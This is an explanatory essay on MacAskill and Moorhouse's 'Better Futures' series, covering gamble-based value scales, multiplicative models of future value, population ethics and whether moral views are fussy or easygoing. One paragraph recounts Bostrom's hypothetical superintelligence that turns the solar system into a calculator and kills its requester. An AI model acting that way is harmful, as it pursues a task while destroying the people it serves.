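# Why aligned, human-led futures might still lose most of the possible value, and whether it matters who leads them

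## What does it mean for a good future to fall far short?

Most work on humanity's long-term prospects concerns disasters such as war, pandemics and, more recently, AI systems that their makers cannot control. A smaller literature considers futures that avoid them. Its central claim is that a civilisation could survive, stay in charge of its machines, grow enormously rich and treat its members well, and still realise only a small part of the value it could have had. *Better Futures*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), sets out this claim at greatest length, in five essays and a supplement. Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at the research organisation Forethought, co-wrote the second and third essays, which contain most of the argument.

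Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay of the series, takes as its test case a future it calls common-sense utopia. In this future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that harms nobody else, and they have many cultures and communities to choose from. Science keeps advancing without putting the world at risk. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and any non-biological minds suffer very little. This is probably close to what most people would describe if asked for the best future they could hope for. MacAskill suggests that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best achievable futures.

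On a first hearing that sounds absurd. Whether it is absurd depends a good deal on what "small" measures.

### A scale made of gambles

The goodness of a whole future has no natural unit, so the essays construct one using a standard method from decision theory, comparing certain outcomes with gambles. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, has value 0. A best feasible future (defined below) has value 1. The value of any other future F, written v(F), is the probability p at which having F for certain would be exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise.

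So a future is worth less than half of the best if a 50–50 gamble between the best and extinction is better than having that future for certain. A future worth a tenth of the best is as good as a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of extinction. Equal distances on the scale are equal gains in value, so going from 0.10 to 0.20 is as large a gain as going from 0.45 to 0.55. Extinction has a value of zero, and a future with more misery in it than anything else could be worse than that and have a negative value, although the series is mostly about good futures.

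The device works for any moral view whose ranking of risky prospects satisfies John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility. The view must compare every pair of prospects and must not rank them in a circle. If one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and the third must be exactly as good as the second. Mixing the same further possibility into two prospects must not reverse their order. These axioms exclude some views, such as the view that a world of monks and a world of explorers are not equally good, yet neither is better than the other. The device can't assign numbers to those worlds on that view, and MacAskill grants that assuming such cases away is a substantive step.

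What the scale does not contain is any theory of what makes a future good. Take someone who would think a gamble on extinction worse than common-sense utopia unless the odds of the best were at least 99 in 100. By definition that person values common-sense utopia at 0.99 and has no reason to think it falls short of anything much. To disagree about the size of the shortfall just is to disagree about which gambles are better. Forethought concedes that its own side of this disagreement is not the intuitive one. If it is right, people should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over the guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. (A near-best future is worth at least 0.9, so a 60 per cent chance of one is worth at least 0.54, which beats anything below a half.)

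Most people recoil from that gamble, but some of the recoil may not be about value. The test ranks prospects by how good they are, not by whether anyone may choose them. Someone could think the gamble better, in that they would rather learn that the world faces it than the sure thing, and still think it gravely wrong to choose it. One reason, which MacAskill mentions, is that taking large risks on behalf of other people may be wrong even when the expected result is good. The ranking is also impartial, so it excludes a parent's special concern for a child. Anyone who tries the test has to set aside both that concern and the objection to risking other people's lives. This is hard, and it is fair to wonder how much their intuitions about staking the species are worth afterwards.

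### Best feasible, near-best, mostly great

The top of the scale is a best feasible future, which is some way below perfection. It is a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, roughly what would happen with one-in-ten-thousand good luck. The percentile depends on a probability distribution, and MacAskill uses the probabilities that someone much better informed than anyone today would assign, while still not knowing how chaotic processes will turn out. If each person's current expectations set the bar instead, anything that improved every possible future would also raise the bar, and humanity would never get nearer to it. The definition is a little imprecise at the top, since it gives the value 1 to every future at or above the percentile, and on some moral views the luckiest of those would be far better than the rest. Raising the bar to match them would only increase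 the shortfall.

Each moral view has its own best feasible future. A hedonist would pick the one with the most pleasure, which might appal someone who cares most about wilderness. The argument does not require describing any of these futures, and MacAskill recommends acting as if people today have almost no idea what the best feasible ones would look like.

A near-best future, or eutopia, is worth at least 90 per cent of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future is worth at least 50 per cent. The discussion below mostly uses the 50 per cent threshold, which was chosen for convenience and has no special moral significance.

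Moral views differ in how many futures they place above that line. The relevant range is the likely futures in which humanity survives and people who want to promote the good *de dicto* push no harder than they do now. To promote the good de dicto is to want to do whatever is best, and to change course on learning that something else is best. A campaigner against poverty who would carry on even after learning that does good without this motive. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very rare in the range, and Forethought suggests under 1 per cent as a rough mark. A view is easygoing if a wide variety of futures in the range are mostly great. For example, a relaxed sort of liberalism holds that material abundance and the freedom to live as one likes are more or less sufficient. On that view, common-sense utopia is at least mostly great, so there is no worry that it falls far short.

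Aligned AI is AI that does what the person or institution directing it intends, whatever their values are, so it can still serve bad aims. *Existential Risks* (2002), an early survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of the ways humanity's prospects could come to nothing, gives an example of failure with a misaligned AI and another with an aligned one. In the first, people give a superintelligent machine a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the second, a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals. The AI is aligned, but the resulting world reflects only the peculiar values of the AI's owners or designers.

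People sometimes use "aligned" more broadly, to describe an AI whose own values are good, which settles much of the question by definition. MacAskill distinguishes the two meanings, and wants advanced AI to be "not merely corrigible" (open to correction by the people in charge of it) but also to have good and reflective values. Somebody would have to decide which values those are, so the aims of whoever directs the AI matter either way.

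### Where the idea came from

The idea that survival might not be enough predates the 2025 series. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and only one of his four classes, the "bang", is sudden extinction. In a "shriek", technologically enhanced successors to humanity arise but achieve only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. The small group with its obedient superintelligence would be a shriek. In a "whimper", a flourishing civilisation gradually changes until the things worth having have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree.

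A year later, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how much there was to lose. It assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the local collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion biological humans, which makes 10²³ people at a time. Common-sense utopia has 10¹¹ people, so on a view that simply adds up good lives, it would hold about a trillionth of the value that this one region could. The region is itself only a small part of what a civilisation might reach. If minds can run on computers, the figures are far larger, and a century's delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing about 10³⁸ potential lives.

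Bostrom concluded from these numbers that a utilitarian should put safety first, caring far more about whether settlement happens than about when. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The calculation requires only that the settlers' lives be worth living. How much better than that they might be hardly enters into it, and the later argument tries to fill that gap.

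Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human values have several dimensions and that losing just one can make a future worthless. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values, but no objection to repetition, might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. He was arguing against the hope that minds that inherited nothing from human morality would still build something wonderful and strange. One reader commented below the post that, because human moralities vary so much, a future that preserved human values might still horrify people who hold some of them. The 2025 series is largely about this second problem.

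In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom renamed futures in which humanity survives but achieves little of the possible value "flawed realisation". In these futures, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that permanently allows only a small part of the achievable value. The machines that inherit the world might lack consciousness. Vast numbers of minds might exist but be much less happy than they could have been, or be very happy but lack some other crucial ingredient. Even if a perfectly reliable genie granted a wish that all of humanity agreed on, humanity could choose a dismally flawed future that seemed best at the time.

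Read strictly, this classification would make a permanent common-sense utopia an existential catastrophe on any view that gives it a tiny fraction of the attainable value, though few people use the phrase that way. Under the paper's rule of thumb, "maxipok", altruists should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. This rule doesn't distinguish among OK futures, even though the differences between them may be enormous.

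In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was under 1 per cent of what it could be. This was a considered guess, not the output of a model. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the third essay of the series, reports that he has since raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

The essays compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island, and this analogy sets their order. The expedition is more likely to succeed if the island is large, visible and close. The island's size represents how easygoing the correct moral view is. It also helps if the ship's navigation works and points the right way, which corresponds to most people with power coming to hold that view and acting on it. Finally, the crew may be able to send out smaller boats, so that the voyage succeeds even if not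 everyone aboard reaches land. This represents a world in which only some people hold the correct view and act on it, and they bargain with the rest. A tiny island makes success less likely, but a good crew can still find it. The analogy understates the difficulty in one respect, because sailors usually know roughly where their island is, while people may not know what a near-best future looks like.

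### Two misreadings

A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best possible one could still be very good. The fraction may be tiny only because the best future is so much better. Moorhouse, replying to a reader in April 2026, acknowledged that talk of fractions can strike the wrong mood. The joy, freedom and discovery in such a future would be real, and could dwarf all the good that humanity has achieved so far. Its inhabitants might have no complaints. On views that put common-sense utopia near zero, much of the lost value is in lives that are never lived, and as Forethought observes, people who do not exist cannot complain. Some will conclude that nothing has been lost. That is a serious position in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, but it is a claim about value, so someone who holds it will rate common-sense utopia higher.

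The argument needs only that outcomes can be better or worse and that this matters somewhat. So it is also a misreading to treat the argument as one only for consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. MacAskill allows that promises, rights, limits on self-sacrifice and special duties to people now alive may all weigh against doing what makes the long-run future best. The argument would not apply to a radical view with no notion of better outcomes, though someone who held such a view would have trouble explaining why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion who are somewhat unhappy.

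The idea that a good future could fall far short also doesn't depend on moral realism, the view that there are facts about value independent of what anyone thinks. Where the essays refer to the correct moral view, MacAskill invites antirealists to substitute the preferences they would each have after ideal reflection. A future can fall far short by that standard as easily as by an objective one. However, the substitution makes a difference to whether people would agree. Reflection might lead different people towards a single moral truth if there is one, but if there are only each person's idealised preferences, agreement between them needs some other explanation.

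## How could a single flaw cost most of the value?

Since the spread of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and ranks fixed by birth. Often, even the people who suffered under these arrangements did not see them as wrong. Forethought adds that the arrangements arose from prevailing moral beliefs, not from a shortage of resources. If that is right, wealth alone would not have ended them, and a rich future could still contain wrongs that nobody in it notices.

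The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues by induction from this history. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, which they thought set them apart from the barbarians, yet they went on crucifying people and keeping slaves. Their progress was real, but they could not see how much remained to be made. Nearly every society has had blind spots that large, and people today judge their own values from much the same position as the Romans did, so they probably have some too. Williams admits that he is no historian and that this view of history is largely his own impression. His argument holds up fairly well even if anyone who grades the past by present values will find it wanting, whatever the true values are, because if Romans and modern liberals disagree this deeply, at least one of them has a serious blind spot.

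His other argument does not rely on history. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that each of 15 independent practices is not catastrophically wrong. The chance that none of them is catastrophically wrong is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent, so more likely than not, at least one is. The errors can also lie in opposite directions. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated something like a million murders a year for decades. If sentience is what counts, the country's slaughter of a hundred million pigs a year may be the catastrophe. And if neither fetuses nor pigs matter morally, a million or so women a year are changing the course of their lives by carrying unplanned pregnancies to term, partly because their culture has taught them that they should.

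Williams writes about wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale and widely shared. A society could be guilty of that and still realise most of the value open to it, so his arguments don't by themselves establish Forethought's conclusion. The essay therefore redefines a moral catastrophe as a sufficiently large loss of value, whoever is to blame. It then observes that, on a surprising range of views, the present world contains one. Someone opposed to abortion sees over 70 million abortions a year, more than a hundred times the number of homicides. A cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, an environmentalist sees widespread loss of species, and many religious people see most of humanity following the wrong faith or none. The essay itself holds that the suffering of farmed animals, tens of billions of them a year, may outweigh most or all of the gains in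 human wellbeing. These views need not imply that the world has got worse, or that extinction would be better.

An optimist can accept all of this and still think that abundance might fix the world's flaws. Similarly, someone with severe chronic pain and an otherwise satisfying life has a low quality of life today, but a cure would put a close-to-ideal life within reach. The argument therefore depends on there being flaws that abundance would not fix.

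### What a rich and free society could get wrong

Population size is the clearest case. Suppose one civilisation supports a trillion people with a wellbeing of 2 each, and another uses the same resources to support a billion people at 100 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is worth 2 trillion and the smaller one 100 billion. A critical-level view counts only wellbeing above some positive level and subtracts any shortfall below it. If that level is 5, the larger population is worth minus 3 trillion and the smaller one 95 billion. The civilisation that is twenty times better on the total view is therefore worse than an empty world on the critical-level view. Variable-value views, which combine total and average wellbeing, can also favour the smaller population. The length of lives raises the same difficulty, since a future of happy but very short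 lives might have negative value on a critical-level view. Few people would demand a larger population, since adding people need not make anyone already alive better off.

A future might also lose most of its value because its people are too much alike. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (April 2026), MacAskill argues that essentially all existing impartial theories of population ethics have a "monoculture problem". Once technology can copy minds and search for the design that yields the most welfare from given resources, these theories favour filling galaxies with copies of the same blissful experience. He proposes a theory on which each additional similar experience adds less value. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a reply from an organisation that funds AI projects meant to serve human flourishing, objects that he is wrong about why variety matters. Following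 John Stuart Mill, it argues that people find out which lives are worth living by trying different ones, and that no theorist can compute the answer in advance. If so, people in a uniform future would lose the means of discovering what it lacked. This would also be a reason to distrust any numerical score for whole futures, including the ones used below.

A civilisation could also go wrong by choosing the wrong theory of wellbeing. Hedonists think that only the quality of conscious experience makes a life go well, objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and preference theorists think that what matters is getting what one wants. Today these theories mostly agree in practice, because money, health and education make people better off according to all of them. Forethought compares them to curves that pass through the same few points and diverge everywhere else. A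 civilisation that can design new kinds of minds would face choices on which the theories disagree widely. It might build "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss without autonomy or growth, and an objective-list theorist could think it had lost almost everything of value. Or it might choose lives full of striving, understanding and friendship, and a hedonist could think it had wasted resources that would have supported far more bliss.

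A mistake in how resources in space are allocated could also lose most of the value. The first wave of settlement beyond the solar system may capture essentially all the resources that civilisation will ever have, and early claims could be very hard to reverse. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", with whichever country or company arrives first keeping what it claims indefinitely. That could leave nearly everything to the few who were most willing and able to grab it. Equal shares for everyone alive at the time would avoid that concentration, but without good opportunities to trade, much would go to people who had no use for it, squandered it or used it for harm. On some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, leaving most of the cosmos untouched might be the only good outcome, but anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing people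 is better than bare rock would see it as forgoing most of the possible value.

Digital minds could greatly outnumber biological people. If they have moral status, a society that treats them as property might leave them far worse off than they could have been. But giving them full voting rights could soon put them in control of most of society, and on views that prize distinctively human values, that might lose almost everything worthwhile.

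The essay lists many other possible flaws. A society might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, permit suffering that it ought to prevent, or lock in its values before thinking hard about them. It might also care less about later years just because they are later. Forethought illustrates this with a society in 2100 that discounts each successive year by 2 per cent. The society can gain some amount of value next year in exchange for losing half that amount every year from 2250 until a million years have passed. In the essay, the society accepts, but the discounted losses are actually about 1.2 times the gain. If the losses started in 2300 instead, they would come to less than half of the gain after discounting, and the society would accept. Without discounting, it would lose about half a million times what it gained.

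The essay says that in many of these cases there is "no safe option" that is great on most reasonable views. Caution doesn't provide one. A society could preserve early twenty-first-century values and miss what further reflection would have taught it, let its values drift until they were worthless, or become so anxious about moral error that it stifled the freedom it needed to improve. Still, the future only has to do well on the correct moral view. The lack of a safe option shows how easily a society could choose wrongly without knowing it. It doesn't show that one wrong choice costs most of the value, so the essay uses a model to argue for that.

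### Value as a product

Suppose the future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of several factors, and its value is the scores multiplied together. The essay's example has six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their product is only 0.021, even though their average of 0.78 sounds like a good future. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would make the future thirty times as valuable.

To see how often this happens, Forethought assumes that every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely on each factor (a uniform distribution), and that the score on one factor gives no information about the others (independence). The average score on each factor is then a half, so the average value of the future is a half to the power of N, which for five factors is 1/32, or about 0.031. Three-quarters of five-factor futures are worth less than 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. The three-factor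 case is like a box whose sides have random lengths of up to a metre, which has a volume of more than half a cubic metre only about 3 per cent of the time.

The essay's figures are correct, but it calls the 99.9th percentile the "best feasible" future here, whereas the series defines that term by the 99.99th. The chance that the product of N such factors exceeds x is

$$P(v > x) = 1 - x\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{(-\ln x)^k}{k!}$$

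and for five factors this puts the 99.99th percentile at about 0.64. That score becomes 1 on the scale on which extinction is 0. A mostly-great future then needs a score above 0.32, and only about 0.6 per cent of futures reach it, roughly one in 160. The average future is worth about 5 per cent of a best feasible one. With the 99.9th percentile as the top of the scale, 1.6 per cent of futures would count as mostly great, so the choice of percentile alone moves the model across the 1 per cent mark that the essay suggests for a fussy view.

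The table varies the other assumptions. MacAskill gives the averages of 0.031 and 0.167, and the remaining entries are new calculations.

| How the scores combine | Average score | Best feasible score (99.99th percentile) | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of 5 independent factors, each 0 to 1 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Product of 3 independent factors, each 0 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 4% |
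| Product of 10 independent factors, each 0 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.08% |
| Product of 5 perfectly correlated factors, each 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Product of 5 independent factors, each 0.5 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 8% |
| Product of 5 independent factors, each 0.8 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 95% |
| Average of 5 independent factors, each 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

### Why multiply?

Averaging the same five scores instead of multiplying them raises the share of mostly-great futures from under 1 per cent to about 62 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a failure in one respect reduces the value of everything else or only removes its own share.

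Some pairs of factors should plainly be multiplied. On the total view, value is the number of lives multiplied by their average wellbeing, so if wellbeing requires feeling, an enormous civilisation of beings who feel nothing is worth nothing. Forethought suggests that views less concerned with scale may have the same structure. For example, a future of happy, free clones lacks diversity, and a future of diverse, happy, engineered drones lacks freedom. Each has much of what matters, but it is natural to think that what is missing lowers the worth of everything else.

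The essay also draws analogies with individual wealth and with a single life. Wealth roughly follows a lognormal distribution, as one would expect if it were the product of many factors. Among people who care most about getting rich, those who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times wealthier than those who do well on most. Similarly, if a person has good relationships, physical health and material comfort but suffers from severe depression, their wellbeing may be closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives.

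Neither analogy gives much support to the idea that value is multiplicative. Wealth is a means to other things, so how people acquire it is poor evidence about how intrinsic goods combine. The depressed person is a better case, but an additive theory can also explain it by giving depression a large negative weight. Anyone who thinks that knowledge, friendship and pleasure each contribute value separately would expect a future without diversity to lose only the value of diversity. The essay doesn't refute this view, but it gives cases that multiplication seems to describe more naturally. A reader could reasonably accept multiplication for some of the listed factors and not for others.

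### Why equal odds, and how many factors?

The uniform distribution has even less support. The essay presents the model as a toy and gives no reason why a score of 0.1 should be as likely as 0.9. A score for how fairly a society shares its resources, for example, has no natural unit. If one person's scores are spread evenly, another person could use the squares of those scores and find the same futures bunched near 0. On views where value depends on sheer scale, the uniform distribution is much too optimistic, because common-sense utopia would score almost nothing for size. For other factors it may be too pessimistic. If a rich and well-advised society always scored at least 0.8 on each of five factors, about 95 per cent of futures would be mostly great even after multiplying the scores. The historical record is some evidence that low scores are common, but it comes from societies that knew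 far less than a future one might.

Five is the smallest number of factors that takes the share of mostly-great futures below 1 per cent, since four give about 1.5 per cent. With enough factors, a future can do well on every one and still lose most of the value. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, an online overview, gives the example of ten scores of 0.9, which multiply to 0.35. But counting the items on the essay's list doesn't give N, the number of independent factors, because the items overlap. What it means to treat digital minds well depends on the right theory of wellbeing, so scoring both as independent factors would partly count one mistake twice.

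A large N also makes the argument harder to act on. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run consequences of AI, raised this problem in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), the summary that accompanied the essay. If value is a product of very many factors, he wrote, people who fix one of them will still get many others wrong. They might raise the value of the future tenfold and still leave it at a billionth of the best possible. The worlds with most at stake would then be those where the factors tend to go right together, perhaps because better reasoning, bargaining and wealth improve them all at once. MacAskill replied that this holds for a hundred factors but maybe not for five, and that people could also aim to make a difference in worlds where society has already got all but one factor right.

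Moorhouse's reply in the same discussion concerned correlation. If the five scores always move together, the value of the future is a single score raised to the fifth power. Its average is 1/6, more than five times the average in the independent case, even though no factor has improved on average. The median rises from about 0.009 to 0.031. About 13 per cent of futures are mostly great, but that understates the change, because correlation also raises the value of the best feasible future, and so the bar for counting as mostly great. About 20 per cent would pass the old bar of 0.32.

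In reality the factors are presumably correlated, but not perfectly. A society that reasons well about population ethics, for example, will probably reason well about wellbeing too. Good institutions could produce such a correlation, and so could a single competent decision-maker, an implication MacAskill finds intriguing but urges people to treat with care. He also notes that a fixed amount of improvement does the most good when spread over all the factors. The advantage is slight for small improvements. Raising the average on one of the five factors from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected value from 0.031 to 0.0375, while raising all five averages to 0.52 increases it to 0.038.

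### Futures worse than nothing

Every score in the model lies between 0 and 1, so no future can be worse than extinction. This is a serious omission, because a civilisation that spread suffering wildlife across the galaxy, or made vast numbers of digital minds miserable, could easily have negative value. The model would need a separate term for whether the future is good or bad overall, with the other factors determining how good or bad. Allowing negative scores wouldn't be enough, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one. With the separate term, some apparent improvements would do harm, since a civilisation that contains mostly misery is worse if it is larger.

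Moorhouse told a reader who suggested that the series assumes a net-positive future that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring (*Better Futures Discussion Thread*, 2026). In draft work, MacAskill estimates that, given moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should get about four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. But he expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities to create goods, and he suspects that work on the upside is the higher priority, though he is far from certain.

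This is a fair reason to narrow the subject, but the model's averages then apply only to futures that are not negative. Suppose one future in ten had the sign of its value reversed. With goods and bads weighted equally, the average for five independent factors would fall from 0.031 to 0.025. With bads weighted four times as heavily, it would be 0.016, and at ten times it would be slightly below zero. One in ten is arbitrary, but the example shows how much the expected value of the future depends on possibilities that the model excludes. The claim that mostly-great futures are rare is safer, because adding bad futures can't make great ones more common.

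### Why utopia seems close

Forethought offers a psychological explanation for why common-sense utopia looks like a mostly-great future even if such futures are very hard to reach. It is based on the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to get used to improvements in their lives. Someone thinks a better job would make life nearly perfect, gets the job, and finds that several other things are still missing. Goods that are just within reach seem more important before we get them than after. Similarly, people who had grown used to common-sense utopia might agree that it was much better than the old world and still see vast room for improvement. If this happened again after each further improvement, they would eventually conclude that the best futures were much further away than their ancestors had supposed.

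This explains why the intuition might mislead, but it is weaker as evidence that it does, because adaptation could distort the later judgement instead. The person with the new job may have stopped noticing how much better life has become, and a restless utopian could be making the same mistake. The essay itself points out another limit of the analogy. People on a treadmill at least feel that something is missing, whereas the inhabitants of a flawed future could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be satisfied with very mediocre circumstances.

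## Which theories of value make the target narrow?

A reader who rejects the product model because they would rather add values together than multiply them would still have to answer Forethought's second argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse sort moral views by how the greatest attainable value grows as a civilisation gains resources (matter, energy, space and time). For each kind of view, they ask whether a wide range of likely futures would be mostly great. They call the view easygoing if so and fussy if not. They conclude that almost every plausible view is fussy, and that the one easygoing kind has serious faults.

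If value has no ceiling, whether the target is narrow depends mainly on the premise that the best use of resources is far better than almost any other. This premise is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. If value has a ceiling, the answer depends on how high the ceiling is, and the essay's criticism of views with a ceiling is stronger than its argument supports.

### Value in proportion to resources

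A view is linear if the greatest attainable value rises in proportion to the resources used. The total view is the standard example, since twice the resources can support about twice as many happy people. Only linear views are separable at large scales, meaning each region of space and time adds its own amount to the total, whatever exists elsewhere.

A civilisation that starts from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies, containing some 10²² stars. If a best feasible future puts all of this to the best use, and bads are negligible, the value of any other future is

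$$v = s \times q$$

where s is the share of the reachable resources that the civilisation uses, and q is the average value it gets from each unit as a fraction of what the best use would give. An ideal society that fills the Milky Way and goes no further has a value of one 20-billionth. Common-sense utopia, if it occupies a single star system, is worth at most about 10⁻²².

Forethought infers that a mostly-great future requires putting almost all reachable resources to almost exactly the best use. This is slightly too strong, because using half the resources perfectly, or all of them half as well as possible, would reach the 50 per cent threshold. But a civilisation could easily fail to do either.

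The condition on resources may be the easier one to meet. If the first wave of settlement captures nearly everything within reach, s could be close to 1 even if no one aims at the good. The argument that linear views are fussy would then depend almost entirely on q.

### How much better is the best use?

If value is separable, each region counts on its own, so the arrangement that gets the most value from one region's resources also does so in every similar region. The best future therefore repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief and simple bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Carl Shulman named the hedonist version "hedonium". If the likely alternatives to the best arrangement yield 60 per cent as much value per unit of resources, any civilisation that fills the reachable universe with one of them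 has a mostly-great future. But if they yield only a thousandth as much, nearly every such civilisation falls far short.

Forethought expects something like the second case, because it thinks value per unit of resources has a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme cases are common enough to greatly affect the total. Wealth, city sizes, the popularity of creative works, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes are all fat-tailed. These examples are weak evidence about what is valuable in itself. A big city or a famous song attracts more people partly because it is already big or famous, and nothing similar makes a good experience better.

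Testimony about experiences is more relevant. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Taken literally, and assuming the bliss lasted five seconds, this makes it about sixty million times as valuable per second as ordinary life. Forethought doubts that either man would really have made the trade. But the two men had very similar brains, as humans do, and minds of other designs might be capable of much better experiences.

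In a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), which MacAskill cites, respondents compared the most intense experience of their lives with the second most intense, and over half said the first was at least twice as intense. This is stronger evidence of a fat tail than it may seem. If intensities follow a power law, so that the chance of exceeding x falls as x to the power of −α, the chance that the top experience is at least twice as intense as the next is 2 to the power of −α. If that chance is one half, α is 1, and the tail is so fat that the distribution has no finite average. If intensities instead followed a thin-tailed exponential distribution and each person had a thousand experiences, only about one person in 500 would report such a ratio.

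However, people answered from memory and about intensity, not value. They were also asked for a multiple, and there are few convenient ones between one and two. The survey supports a fat tail among human experiences, but it can't show how far the tail extends beyond them.

Forethought adds that uncertainty about the tail is enough, because averaging a thin-tailed distribution with a fat-tailed one gives a fat-tailed one. That is correct, but it doesn't make mostly-great futures rare. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that likely uses are two-thirds as good as the best and that they are a millionth as good. They should then think that a civilisation that fills the reachable universe has about an even chance of a mostly-great future. The averaging does show that far more value is at stake if the tail is fat.

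The essay also points out that the space of possible uses is astronomically large, and that most of them have essentially no value. But the relevant uses are the ones that future people would want, and on most moral views those will be much better than a random arrangement. The best reason to accept the premise is probably that it would be a remarkable coincidence if what people happened to want, for reasons unconnected with the correct theory of value, were at least half as valuable as the best possible use of matter. This seems fairly persuasive for a hedonist. It is less persuasive for someone who values friendship and understanding, which people already want, although they might want versions far below the best possible.

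Even a classical utilitarian might not want to fill space with happiness. They might instead try to maximise the chance of creating infinite value, bargain with whoever runs the universe, if it is a simulation, or trade "acausally" with distant civilisations, where each side does its part because it can predict that the other will. A sensible agent would try the most promising options first, so extra resources would bring diminishing returns. MacAskill replies that the future would still have to aim at something very specific and unusual. That seems right, because these possibilities weaken the condition on how many resources are needed but not the condition on how they are used.

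### Luck rarer than one in ten thousand

The calculations above assume that a best feasible future uses nearly everything well, but the bar for counting as one is only the 99.99th percentile. In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a reader, OscarD, asked whether anything important happens in the last 0.01 per cent. On an extreme enough view, most of the value would be there. MacAskill's reply addressed only the graph OscarD had drawn to accompany the question.

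Linear views do face this problem. Suppose that only one future in a million makes ideal use of the whole reachable universe, and that the future at the 99.99th percentile makes ideal use of one galaxy. That future then counts as a best feasible future, so an ideal Milky Way has a value of 1 instead of one 20-billionth, just because the best outcomes are so unlikely. The essay's figure therefore holds only if there is at least a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a civilisation uses almost everything almost perfectly, presumably because somebody sets out to.

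A lower bar does not necessarily make the target wide. If the values of futures follow a power law near the top, with tail exponent α, the share that reach at least half the value of the 99.99th percentile is 2^α in 10,000. That share is 2 in 10,000 when α is 1, and it exceeds 1 per cent only when α is above about 6.6, which is a fairly thin tail. A view would become easygoing if many futures were bunched just below the 99.99th percentile in value, for example if one in twenty produced a single good galaxy and almost none did better.

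The problem is more serious for averages. Suppose one future in 100,000 is a million times as good as the one at the percentile. That possibility alone adds 10 to the expected value of the future, on a scale that is supposed to stop at 1. "Flourishing", the expected value of the future given survival, then no longer measures how close humanity is to the top. A higher percentile would solve this, but would make the best feasible future depend on even less likely luck. Bounded views avoid the problem if a future at the percentile is already close to the upper bound.

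### Why have a ceiling?

On a linear view, a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of common-sense utopia. If common-sense utopia has 10⁻²² of the value of a near-best future, the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times better. Many people find this fanatical, and the same problem arises at larger probabilities. A 10 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia twenty times the size is twice as good as the certainty of the original.

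One response is to say that additional resources add less and less value, so that total value either grows forever at a falling rate or levels off below a ceiling. If value instead grew faster than resources, people should accept a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner, which few people believe. Forethought sets aside the views on which growth slows but never stops, saying that they are fussier than bounded views, not separable, and still fanatical when the potential value is large enough. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked what justifies choosing a hard limit over a logarithm, which also has diminishing returns.

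The essay has good reasons to find logarithmic views implausible, but these views are not fussy, even though they are fussier than a bounded view. Suppose that value is the logarithm of one plus the number of star systems that humanity puts to ideal use. Common-sense utopia is then worth only 1.4 per cent of the best possible future, but ideal use of the whole Milky Way is worth 53 per cent. A civilisation that uses the whole reachable universe a thousandth as well as it could gets 86 per cent. A future therefore needs much less scale and efficiency to do well on this view than on the linear view.

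### A ceiling on the whole universe

The most natural bounded view sets a limit on the value of the universe as a whole. Forethought argues that such a view is linear in practice, because humanity's share of the universe is so small.

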